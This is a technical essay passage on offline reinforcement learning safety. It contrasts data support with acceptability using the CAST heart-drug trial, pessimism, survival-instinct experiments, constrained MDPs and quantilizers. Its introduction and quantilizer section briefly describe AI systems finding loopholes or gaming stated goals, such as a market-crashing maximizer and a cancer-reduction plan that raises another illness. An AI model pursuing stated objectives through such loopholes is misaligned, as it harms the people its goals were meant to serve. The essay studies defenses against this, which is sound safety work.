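# Why Being Supported by the Data Is Not the Same as Being Acceptable

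## Two questions about an action: is it in the data, and is it acceptable?

Many methods for making AI systems safer keep a system close to behavior that already appears in its data. For example, a program that recommends treatments may be limited to those that doctors have often given. Developers of chat models add a penalty during training when a model's output drifts too far from that of an earlier version. The reasoning is that a system's predictions are least reliable for unfamiliar behavior, which is also where the system is most likely to find loopholes in its instructions. These methods check only whether an action is familiar, not whether it is safe, lawful or something anyone would endorse. Because familiar actions usually are acceptable, people can easily mistake familiarity for permission. This mistake caused problems in a medical case that was unusually well measured.

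### The heart drugs

People who survive a heart attack often have premature beats, contractions of the heart's lower chambers that come out of step with the regular rhythm. DeMets and Friedman recount in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that by the 1980s cardiologists knew frequent premature beats were associated with a fourfold higher death rate. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very well, and patients tolerated them better than older drugs. According to NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), doctors inferred that since the beats meant a higher risk of sudden death and the drugs removed the beats, the drugs should lower the risk. By the spring of 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one drug or the other, according to the manufacturers' estimate, which James Maloney reported that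 September in the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. But in a survey done before the trial's results came out, only about half of the cardiologists who replied gave antiarrhythmic drugs of any kind to patients like those in the trial.

Earlier trials had not shown that antiarrhythmic drugs prevented deaths, but the benefit seemed so obvious that many doctors thought a placebo-controlled trial would be unethical. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) went ahead anyway and began enrolling in June 1987. It took people with a recent heart attack, at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs (the third was moricizine). The investigators then randomized only the patients whose premature beats had fallen by at least 80%, assigning each either to the drug that had worked or to a matching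 placebo. CAST therefore tested the drugs only in people for whom they had the effect doctors wanted. Its designers planned a one-sided statistical test, since demonstrating harm was not their main objective. The independent board that monitored the trial added an advisory boundary for harm.

In April 1989 the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) counted 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs (7.7%) and 22 among 725 on placebo (3.0%), over an average of ten months. Arrhythmic deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests came to 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The full report of 1991, which included late data, counted 63 deaths or resuscitated arrests among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Testing of moricizine also stopped that year. In a redesigned two-week run-in, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine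 and 3 on placebo.

Suppose somebody had trained a system in 1988 on hospital records that listed each patient's condition, the prescription and the count of premature beats afterwards. It would have recommended encainide or flecainide for patients like those in CAST, because the drugs lowered the beat count. A check for unusual prescriptions would not have flagged them, because they were common. The beat count was a proxy, a recorded quantity that people use in place of the one that matters, which here was survival.

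### Logged data and the defenses built on it

Hospital records like these are logged data, which means they record past situations, the actions somebody took in them and sometimes the results. The behavior policy is whoever or whatever took the actions, and researchers write it as a probability for each action in each situation. In the 1988 records, it is the habits of American cardiologists. Its support is the set of situation-action pairs that it takes with more than zero probability. Coverage is how much data there is on an action in a given kind of situation, and an action can be in the support with almost no coverage. An action is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is outside the distribution that produced the data, or rare under it. Nobody observes the support directly, so in practice the line between actions inside and outside it is a little arbitrary. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in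 *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, draw it at a small probability threshold rather than at zero.

Offline reinforcement learning needs a line between actions that are in the data and actions that aren't, because it learns a policy from logged data alone, without trying actions out. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task as answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the doctor had done something else. To do better than the doctors, a learner has to answer some of these questions. If nobody gave a treatment, the learner has to extrapolate from the data to predict what it would have done.

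Extrapolation errors don't average out, because the learner picks the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose twenty untried treatments are equally useless, and each value estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty estimates are too low is less than one in a million. So the learner almost certainly picks a treatment it overrates, and because the true values are equal, the highest estimate is also the largest overestimate. Trying the treatment would soon reveal the error, but an offline learner can't do that, and in problems with many steps the inflated value also feeds into its estimates for earlier steps.

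*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this extrapolation error and proposes that a learned policy should keep to much the same situations and actions as the data. The problem appeared in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), where Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues trained several algorithms on 10 million recorded steps of Atari games, all played by one partly trained program. Many of the algorithms played worse than the program that made the recordings.

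Mistakes also compound. Levine and colleagues consider a favorable case, in which a learner copies an expert whose every recorded action is correct. If the learner errs at a rate ε in familiar situations, the best possible bound on its total mistakes over H steps still grows like H²ε, because one mistake can lead it into situations the data never covered, where it keeps making more. If the expert could also label the new situations the learner reaches, the bound would grow only like Hε. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, leaving constants aside, the first bound is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, and the second is one mistake in total.

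An OOD defense is any method that penalizes, blocks or defers actions because they are rare or absent in the data. Some defenses keep the learned policy's probabilities close to the behavior policy's. Others allow anything inside the estimated support, or only actions that actually occur in the dataset. Pessimism instead assumes low value for actions on which there is little data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes it as a subtraction:

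pessimistic value(s, a) = estimated value(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and Γ is a penalty that is large where coverage is poor. The learner picks the action with the highest pessimistic value. Researchers have proved guarantees for this rule. However, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered actions "even if the true value in those regions might be high".

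Γ depends only on how much data there is for the action. Harm can affect the result only through the estimated value, and only if the recorded rewards reflect the harm, which the rewards in the 1988 records would not have done.

### Common or rare, acceptable or unacceptable

An action is acceptable if a stated standard of safety, law or endorsement permits it. Here the standard is the patient's survival and health. An action can be common or rare in the data, and either acceptable or unacceptable by that standard, which gives four combinations.

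| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Beta blockers after a heart attack | Encainide or flecainide for patients like those in CAST |
| **Rare** | A better treatment that most doctors do not prescribe | A tenfold overdose that no doctor has prescribed |

An OOD defense allows the actions in the top row and blocks those in the bottom row. It correctly blocks the overdose, which is what people build it for, and correctly allows the beta blockers, which improved survival, apparently by some route other than suppressing premature beats, according to Maloney. It makes the wrong decision in the other two cells.

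In real medical records, suboptimal treatments can outnumber optimal ones, as Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*. The reasons include patients' preferences, lack of time in clinics, differences in doctors' experience and conflicting trials. A method that severely penalizes unfamiliar actions may then keep recommending what doctors usually do, even where another treatment in the records works better. To address this, the researchers resampled diabetes and sepsis records so that less common treatments made up a larger share of the training data. They estimated that this substantially improved expected health outcomes over both standard care and the same method without resampling.

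They also wrote safety guidelines into the problem as separate constraints, with a cost for each violation. They did not expect the frequencies to reflect the guidelines, because the doctors in the records may not have followed them strictly.

### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose a log contains 1,000 decisions about patients who are alike in every recorded respect. Doctors gave treatment A 700 times, B 290 times, C 10 times and D never. The defense drops any treatment that makes up less than 5% of the decisions, or fewer than 50, so it keeps A and B and drops C and D.

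Fujimoto and colleagues use a very similar rule. They divide each action's estimated probability by that of the most common action and keep only the actions whose ratio exceeds a threshold. The ratio is 1 for A, about 0.41 for B, about 0.014 for C and zero for D, so a threshold of 0.1 or 0.3 also keeps only A and B.

C and D both warrant caution. If C kills one patient in ten, there is still a 35% chance that ten patients in a row survive it, so a record of no deaths in ten patients is very weak evidence that C is safe. The data contain no record of D.

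The rule keeps A and B even if one of them is harmful, and it drops C even if C is the best of the four treatments. Tightening the threshold doesn't solve this, because at 50% the rule keeps only A, which could be the harmful treatment.

The general argument involves two possible worlds, one where B is harmless and one where B damages the kidneys ten years later but nobody has noticed. Doctors act on what they believe, and they believe the same things in both worlds, so they make the same 1,000 decisions. A rule based only on frequencies therefore gets the same input in both worlds and must give the same output. Whether it permits B or forbids it, the rule is wrong in one of the two worlds.

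Randomizing does not solve this problem. A rule that permits B with probability p errs with probability p in the harmful world and 1 − p in the harmless one. These probabilities sum to one, so the rule errs at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. A larger sample would not help either, because a million decisions in the same proportions would also look the same in both worlds.

Telling the two worlds apart requires information from outside the frequencies, such as a cost label, a rule, a constraint or somebody's judgment of the case. The general term for such information is a specification. The two worlds need not be equally likely. If harmless worlds are far more common, a rule based on frequencies can do well on average and still fail badly in the others.

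### What recorded outcomes add

Logged data often include the results of actions, which can distinguish cases that action frequencies cannot. If the records show that patients given treatment B die much more often than those given treatment A, the two treatments no longer look alike. Offline reinforcement learning depends on this information.

Data that include outcomes can still mislead. Suppose 35 of the 700 patients given A died (5%), and 29 of the 290 given B (10%). B may be twice as deadly. Or doctors may have reserved B for sicker patients, 15% of whom would have died without it. In that case, about 43 or 44 of the 290 would have died without B, so it saved 14 or 15 lives. As in the two-worlds argument, the records look the same either way unless they include how sick each patient was.

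In CAST and its moricizine sequel, patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths and arrests than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. Adjusting for differences such as age and heart function removed only part of the gap. So the patients whose beats were successfully suppressed were at lower risk to begin with, and a doctor who compared them with the other patients would tend to credit the drug for that lower risk. The randomized comparison avoided this error because everyone in it had responded to a drug, and chance alone decided who kept taking one.

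The outcome in the records may also be the wrong one, as the premature beats were, or the records may be too coarse to show the harm. Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine* alleged that the new antiarrhythmic drugs caused deaths on the scale of a war. In *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) looked for those deaths in national statistics and did not find them. Coronary deaths fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, with no temporary increase as sales of the drugs rose and fell. Their analysis ruled out an effect of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

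That is a strong reply to Moore, but it does not justify giving the drugs to patients like those in CAST. If all 200,000 users had shared the trial's excess mortality, about 9,400 more people would have died in ten months, and Anderson and colleagues would probably have seen the increase. Most users were presumably at lower risk than the trial's patients. Still, a treatment that more than doubled the death rate in a well-defined group produced no visible change in the national curve.

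Some standards are not about outcomes. For example, a hospital that treats people without their consent wrongs them even if they all recover, and its survival data will not show this.

### What people do and what people approve

Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which are what people approve or disapprove of. A frequency rule treats the two as the same. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, take the distinction from Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) and build it into a program that learns norms from English sentences. For each behavior, the program has separate entries for prevalence, from "never" to "continuously", and for evaluation as obligatory, optional or impermissible. It can store one without the other. Their standard example is cheating, which is common but which few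 people would call permissible.

Action frequencies show how common an action is in the data. Using an out-of-distribution (OOD) defense to test whether an action is acceptable treats how common it is as an evaluation of it.

The heart drugs complicate this picture because doctors both commonly prescribed them and approved of them, some so strongly that they thought a placebo group unethical. The descriptive and injunctive norms agreed, but both were wrong about survival for the patients CAST studied. Asking cardiologists in 1988 for their judgment would have added information that the prescribing frequencies lacked, but that information would have been misleading. Whether the drugs were acceptable therefore depends on the standard used. In 1988 they met the standard of professional endorsement but not that of helping patients live longer, and it took a randomized trial to find this out.

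### Frequency as evidence

Frequency is still some evidence that an action is acceptable, because competent people avoid obvious disasters. If a treatment killed patients immediately, doctors would not have given it 700 times. People also tend to stop a practice when it goes wrong, which ends the record of it. CAST's board stopped the encainide and flecainide arms after only about 15% of the expected events, and according to Anderson and colleagues, sales of that class of drugs fell by 75% after the results came out. A practice that continues through a long record has at least lasted despite people's chances to stop it. Courts also give custom some weight.

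To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all candidate treatments are harmful and the rest are acceptable, and that 60% of the acceptable ones become common practice but only 10% of the harmful ones do. Knowing that a treatment is common is then useful evidence, because it raises the probability that the treatment is acceptable from 50% to six in seven, or about 86%.

But this conclusion depends almost entirely on the 10% figure, which depends on whether the people who produced the data could see the harm. If harmful treatments become common as often as acceptable ones, a treatment's frequency is not evidence that it is acceptable. Frequency is also stronger evidence when people decide independently. Often they do not, so 700 prescriptions may reflect far fewer than 700 separate judgments. Cialdini and colleagues, for example, found that people littered more in a place that was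 already littered.

The harm from the heart drugs was very hard for any one doctor to see. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives survival at one year as 95% on placebo and 90% on the drugs. A cardiologist with twenty such patients on the drugs would have seen about one more death in a year than on placebo, in a group where everyone already expected some sudden deaths.

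## Robot-control experiments: pessimism is safe when the data are safe

In simulated robotics, unlike with the heart drugs, harm is usually easy to see, such as when a robot falls over. Researchers can also retrain the robot with a wrong reward, which nobody could do in a hospital. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) did this on a large scale in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* and found that pessimistic learners often learned good and safe behavior from rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the exact opposite of the true ones. This is strong evidence that staying close to the data can produce safe behavior.

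### A penalty for thin data

A common form of the pessimism penalty is β/√n(s, a), where n(s, a) is the number of times the log contains action a in situation s and β sets how cautious the learner is. The penalty uses a square root because the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves the penalty.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates pessimism with a choice between slot machines, some of which have very few recorded plays. Suppose one machine paid an average of 0.60 over 400 plays and another paid an average of 0.90 over 4 plays. With β = 1, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.50, so the pessimistic values are 0.55 and 0.40, and the learner picks the first machine.

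In problems with many steps, the learner works backwards from the last step. An action's value is its recorded reward plus the value of the situation it leads to, minus the penalty. If an action isn't in the log, the learner gives it a floor value lower than any it could get within the data. So a recorded action also gets a low value if it leads to a situation the log doesn't cover.

### The lava grid

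Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key. The true reward is +1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action. The log contains 500 runs. In 100 of them the agent takes the best route to the key and stays there until time runs out. In the other 400 the recording ends when the agent touches the lava.

Behavior cloning, which copies the most common action in each situation, went into the lava and scored −1.19. The pessimistic learner reached the key and scored 0.92, the best possible result. It did so whether the rewards were true, zero, random or negated.

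The agent touched lava in 80% of the runs, so a rule based on frequency would have allowed it. The count penalty also favors the lava route. The log has 400 records of the lava route and 100 of the key route at the point where they split, so the penalties are 0.05β and 0.1β respectively. The learner avoided the lava because of the floor value. With zero rewards and β = 0, the researchers' formula sets the floor at −1. The key route is then worth 0, while the lava route is worth −1 because the log contains nothing after the lava. Li and colleagues note that they did not need the count penalty, since nothing in this grid happens by chance.

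Suppose the recording had continued after the lava until step 20, as it did for the key, so that the lava route had no gap. With zero rewards, each step after the fork would incur a penalty of 0.05β on the lava route and 0.1β on the key route, so for any positive β the learner would walk into the lava. Its safe behavior therefore depended on somebody's decision to end a run when the agent touched lava, and that decision served as the specification.

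### What the theorem proves

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They define a cost that is 1 for any situation-action pair outside the support and 0 for any pair inside it. They then consider how to maximize the recorded reward, which may be right or wrong, while keeping the total cost at zero.

Pessimism has the same effect as giving the learner this constraint explicitly. A sufficiently pessimistic learner has to do nearly as well as any policy the data cover, under every reward function that matches the logged rewards within the data, however low its rewards are elsewhere (down to some limit). One such function is the recorded reward minus a large penalty for each step outside the support. A policy that does well under this function can only rarely leave the support. So the learned policy comes close to solving the constrained problem, and it comes closer as pessimism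 and the amount of data increase. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) similarly points out that when a method allows only actions in the data, its updates are equivalent to giving every state-action pair outside the dataset the lowest possible reward.

Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. It concerns the whole future of a run, unlike a rule that checks one action at a time. In the lava grid, behavior cloning took an action that appeared in the data and ended up where the data stopped.

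So far the argument has not used the true reward. To show that a policy that stays within the data also behaves well, the theorem requires an assumption called positive data bias. Data have this bias if every policy that stays within them and is nearly optimal for the recorded reward is also nearly optimal for the true reward. The recorded reward can then be wrong without doing much damage. The theorem also assumes that the data cover the best policy, and it does not account for the practical difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data.

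Positive bias can arise when an optimal policy produced the data, because following that policy is then the only way to stay inside them. It can also come from length bias, which means that longer runs are closer to optimal. This happens when people stop a run that is failing or about to become dangerous.

To estimate the bias of a dataset, Li and colleagues train policies on zero, random and negated rewards and score each one by the true reward. They then compute:

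estimated positive bias = J* / max(J* − J_worst, 0)

J* is an estimate of the best achievable score, and J_worst is the lowest of the three scores. If even the worst policy reaches J*, the estimated positive bias is infinite. The calculation requires true scores, so someone who has only the log and an unreliable reward cannot use it to check whether the log is positively biased.

### Sixteen thousand agents

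The researchers trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, mostly on two standard benchmarks. In one task, hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward quickly without falling. A run ends early if the robot drops too low, tilts too far or moves a joint too fast. In another task, halfcheetah, a simulated robot also has to run forward, but every run lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot performs.

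The table gives scores for ATAC, one of the algorithms that Li and colleagues proved to have the survival instinct. A score of 100 is roughly expert level. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from many policies, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of medium and expert runs.

| Data | Behavior policy | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
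| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, the negated reward penalizes the robot for staying upright and moving forward, yet the robot trained on it stayed up for an average of 998 out of 1,000 steps. The recorded runs stop when the robot is about to fall, so the only way to stay inside the data for long is to keep hopping. Imitation can't explain the result, because the policy that produced the data averaged only 457 steps.

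In the halfcheetah data, bad runs are as long as good ones. If 100 is the best achievable score, the estimated positive bias is about 1.7 for the medium halfcheetah data, compared with about 12 for the medium hopper data. On halfcheetah, all three wrong rewards gave scores close to the behavior policy's on the medium data and well below the behavior policy's on the medium-expert data. On the expert data, however, ATAC scored above 92 with every wrong reward, as the theorem predicts for data from a nearly optimal policy.

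The medium-replay row shows that the reward can matter more when the data are diverse. When many policies contributed to a log, an agent can stay within the data in many ways, not all of them good. On these hopper data, ATAC did very well with the true reward but scored less than half as much with the negated reward.

Some algorithms did much worse. On medium data from a two-legged walking robot, Conservative Q-learning, a popular method that is pessimistic by design, scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward. The researchers also chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each reward, from at most four settings, by testing which scored best on the real task. So the true reward had some influence on the wrong-reward results. Somebody with only a log and a wrong reward could not have tuned the algorithms this way.

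### Other tests of whether the reward matters

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had independently found the same thing on many standard datasets. When they replaced all the rewards with zeros or a constant, the learned policies did about as well as policies trained on the true rewards, or better. The rewards did matter when the data were highly varied or came from several tasks.

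This makes it hard to compare methods of learning a reward from human preferences, since a useless reward model can look excellent on such data. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built new datasets, mainly from the recorded training histories of simulated robot arms. Staying near these data did little to make up for a poor reward. When the task was to press a button from above, the true reward led to success in 88% of attempts, compared with only 10% for a standard reward model trained on 500 preference judgments. For closing a box, the figures were 93% and 10%.

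Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as well as the true one, to separate the effect of the reward from that of the data. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes a similar comparison for every task, between a policy trained on true rewards and one trained on zeros. In most tasks the zero-reward policy's performance was near the bottom of the range, so the reward mattered on those data.

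### When the bias runs against the user

Li and colleagues show that offline learning succeeds if either the reward is correct or the data are positively biased, assuming the data cover the best policy. They also warn that a dataset's bias can go against what the user wants, and that the correct reward would then not lead to the right behavior. The two claims are consistent because the warning applies when the right behavior is absent or nearly absent from the data.

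Suppose a delivery robot's log contains only trips across a playground. Its owner now adds a penalty of 10 for crossing, but the log has no trips around it, so the learner gives that route the lowest possible value, say −100. The reward is now correct, but the robot keeps crossing the playground because the penalty for unfamiliar behavior is larger than the penalty for crossing.

The researchers apply the same reasoning to social bias. Offline learners can reproduce gender and racial biases in their data, and relabeling the data with a different reward may not easily correct this. They advise thinking harder about data collection and documenting the process.

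### How far offline learning is "intrinsically safe"

The paper also describes offline reinforcement learning as "intrinsically safe" when the data are safe. If the data cover only safe situations and some safe policy stays within those situations, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will very probably visit only safe situations. The behavior policy doesn't have to be safe. The hopper's behavior policy was unsafe, but each recorded run ends just before the fall, as the researchers explain on the project's web page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*.

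Li and colleagues consider this a mild condition because people can remove unsafe situations from the data afterwards. But whoever removes them has to know which ones are unsafe. Before training on wrong rewards, the researchers deleted the last step of each hopper run that ended in a fall, because the dataset gave only a placeholder for what came next. They also point out that a recorded fall would count as part of the data, so the robot could stay within the support by falling.

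Their direct test of safety used 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated tasks that a small robot must complete while avoiding hazards. The data record a cost for each step, and the researchers removed every step with a nonzero cost before running two ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. Someone had therefore already labeled what was unsafe, and the algorithms only had to stay within the remaining data.

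Even so, ATAC exceeded the cost limit in 7 of the 16 tasks, in one case by a factor of almost six. The other algorithm, PSPI, exceeded it in 10. The best specialized safe-learning algorithm for each task exceeded it in 9, though never by a factor of more than about two and a half. So filtering followed by ordinary pessimism is a reasonable method if the labels exist, but these results don't show that pessimism can replace the labels.

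Other researchers sometimes conflate being supported by the data with being acceptable. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026), for instance, describes pessimism as a way to stop an agent from executing "unseen and potentially hazardous behaviors". Unseen behavior may well be hazardous, but hazards can also be common in the data, like the lava in the grid, which appeared in four runs out of five.

### Separate limits for cost and divergence

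The standard way to state a safety requirement explicitly is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a task in terms of situations, actions, rewards and the probabilities of what happens next. The constrained version adds a cost function, which says how much harm each step does, and a limit on the total. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, give the usual offline form:

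maximize expected total reward
subject to expected total cost ≤ κ
and D(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε

Here π is the learned policy and π_β is the behavior policy. D measures how far the two diverge, κ is the cost limit, and ε is the divergence limit.

A small example shows why both limits are necessary. A warehouse robot can take the main aisle, the packing area where people work, or a back corridor. In the log, it chose these routes 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. Their estimated rewards are 6, 10 and 12. Each trip through the packing area has a cost of 1, and the other routes have none. Suppose the average cost per trip can be at most 0.1, and the divergence limit lets the learner move at most 40 percentage points of probability between routes.

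| Policy | Main aisle | Packing area | Back corridor | Estimated reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior policy | 50% | 40% | 10% | 8.2 | 0.4 |
| Best under the divergence limit only | 10% | 40% | 50% | 10.6 | 0.4 |
| Best under the cost limit only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 12.0 | 0 |
| Best under both limits | 40% | 10% | 50% | 9.4 | 0.1 |

The behavior policy has a divergence of zero but four times the permitted cost, so tightening the divergence limit would bring the learner closer to a policy that breaks the cost limit. Adding the cost limit prevents this, but on its own it lets the learner send every trip through the back corridor, the route with the least data. If pallets often block the corridor and its true reward is only 2, the policy under the cost limit alone earns 2.0, while the policy under both limits earns 4.4. The learner therefore needs the cost limit to avoid harm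 that is well represented in the data and the divergence limit to avoid relying on bad estimates.

The cost limit controls only the average, so even with both limits in place, the robot still walks through the packing area on one trip in ten.

### Where the cost labels come from

Keswani and colleagues try to rule out violations in individual situations as well as on average. From the cost recorded at each step, their method estimates the worst violation still to come. If a violation seems avoidable, the method trains the policy to earn more reward; otherwise, it trains the policy to make violations smaller. In both cases, another term keeps the policy's actions close to those in the data. The method also excludes from its updates any recorded action it estimates to be unsafe when a safe choice exists. A method based only on support would have no basis for excluding such an action. In their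 benchmark tests, the method stayed within the cost limit every time and earned returns comparable to or higher than those of its competitors.

The designers of the simulated tasks, not the method, decided what counts as a violation. They wrote rules that the simulator applied at every step. The resulting costs come with the dataset, which is part of the same benchmark collection that Li and colleagues used for their safety test. Somebody also has to choose a limit on the total cost. The benchmark uses limits of 20, 40 and 80, so a policy with a total of 30 fails the strictest and passes the other two. Outside simulation, researchers have applied constrained learning to medical treatment and have tried to infer constraints from demonstrations.

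A different approach is to make the support itself safe. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, write that the usual constraints in offline learning "do not imply safety", because an ordinary dataset can include unsafe situations. They begin with a set of safe situations and a behavior policy that is supposed to stay inside it. The policy doesn't have to be good at the task, and can be either a hand-written controller with some randomness added or one trained on a dataset that contains only safe steps. The learner then improves on it without needing to visit unsafe situations or see cost labels during training, but only because somebody defined the safe set beforehand.

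Any mistake in the safe set can grow during learning. With a fixed list of actions, the method multiplies each action's probability under the behavior policy by exp(Q/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here Q is the action's estimated value, and λ sets how strongly the learner holds to the behavior policy. An action with zero probability stays at zero, however high its estimated value. But if an unsafe action is included by mistake with a probability of 1%, and its estimated value is 7λ higher than that of the only alternative, its probability rises to about 92%.

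## Staying close to a trusted distribution: quantilizers and KL penalties

In the last example, an unsafe action's probability rose from 1% to 92% because the learner favored actions with high estimated values. Some methods try to limit such increases directly by keeping the agent close to a base distribution, which is behavior that people trust, often that of humans. A quantilizer can make an action at most a fixed number of times more likely than it is under the base distribution. A KL penalty has no such cap, but it lowers the agent's score more the further the agent moves from the base distribution. Both methods work well against harmful actions that are rare in the base distribution, but much less well against common ones.

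### Sampling from the top of a distribution

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, proposed quantilizers as an alternative to agents that maximize a stated goal. MIRI's *New paper* gives the example of a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions in the base distribution by stated utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. If the base distribution is 100 equally likely plans and q is 0.1, the quantilizer picks one of the ten highest-scoring. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions in the base distribution.

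In this example, each of the top ten plans had a probability of 1% and now has 10%. In general, a quantilizer multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/q. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) a hidden cost, meaning harm that the stated utility leaves out. The cost can't be negative. Then:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a

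so Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

Multiplying the first line by c(a) and summing over all actions gives the second. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most the base distribution's expected hidden cost divided by q. This holds for every possible cost function, so nobody needs to know what the hidden cost is.

No other rule with the same guarantee achieves more stated utility. If a rule gave some action more probability than D(a)/q, a cost function that was zero everywhere except on that action would violate the bound. Within these caps, a rule achieves the most stated utility by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the caps allow, which is what a quantilizer does.

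Quantilization protects well against bizarre plans. In one of MIRI's examples, a system tasked with reducing cancer rates does so by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. If one in a million plans in the base distribution is like this, a 0.1-quantilizer picks such a plan with probability at most 1 in 100,000, however high the plan scores.

### How much harm the base distribution can contain

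Suppose 5% of the actions in the base distribution have a hidden cost of 1 and the rest have none. The expected cost of the base distribution is 0.05, so the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is 0.5. The quantilizer reaches this bound if all the harmful actions score in the top tenth, because they then make up half of it. If harm is unrelated to the score, about 5% of the top tenth is harmful and the expected cost stays at about 0.05. If all the harmful actions score below the top tenth, the quantilizer never picks them.

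With 10% harmful actions, the bound is 1, so even an agent that always takes a harmful action satisfies it. The table shows the largest share of harmful choices that the guarantee permits.

| Harmful share of the base distribution | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The guarantee puts no limit on the chance of harm when the harmful share is at least q. So someone who wants to choose from the best 1% of human plans needs humans whose plans are harmful much less than 1% of the time.

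The worst case is plausible when whatever raises the score also causes the harm. Suppose encainide and flecainide, which suppressed premature beats best, made up 10% of prescriptions for patients like those in CAST. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranked prescriptions by how well they suppressed the beats would have prescribed only these two drugs.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. Suppose harm occurs only if an agent takes three particular steps in a row, each with an independent 5% chance under the base distribution. The chance of all three is one in 8,000. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 can raise each step's chance to 50%, and the chance of harm to one in eight. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this because it increases the chance of harm at most tenfold, but the agent has to rank entire plans in advance. MIRI reports that Taylor had already shown that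 ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that the method depends strongly on how people specify the base distribution.

### What teachers leave out

When is it reasonable to expect little hidden harm in human behavior? Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives a formal answer. He divides an agent's true performance into an explicit reward U, which the designer states, and an implicit reward I, which the designer leaves unstated. The agent also has demonstrations, with distribution D. The demonstrations are k-adequate if

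E[I(a)] ≥ −k, where a comes from D

This means the demonstrators' own unstated losses average at most k. Carey reasons that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but must then demonstrate it properly. For example, a teacher who forgets to mention red lights should at least stop at them. On this view, a teacher can safely leave a mistake out of the stated reward only if the teacher rarely makes it.

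By Taylor's bound, if the implicit reward is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q, where k is the base distribution's hidden cost.

The condition that the implicit reward is never positive matters because hidden gains could otherwise offset hidden losses in the average. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden gain of 10 and the other half a hidden loss of 10. The average is zero, so the demonstrations are k-adequate with k = 0. But if the harmful half scores better on the stated reward, a 0.5-quantilizer picks only harmful actions and loses 10 every time. Carey proves that if hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If losses have a limit but gains do not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or plain optimization.

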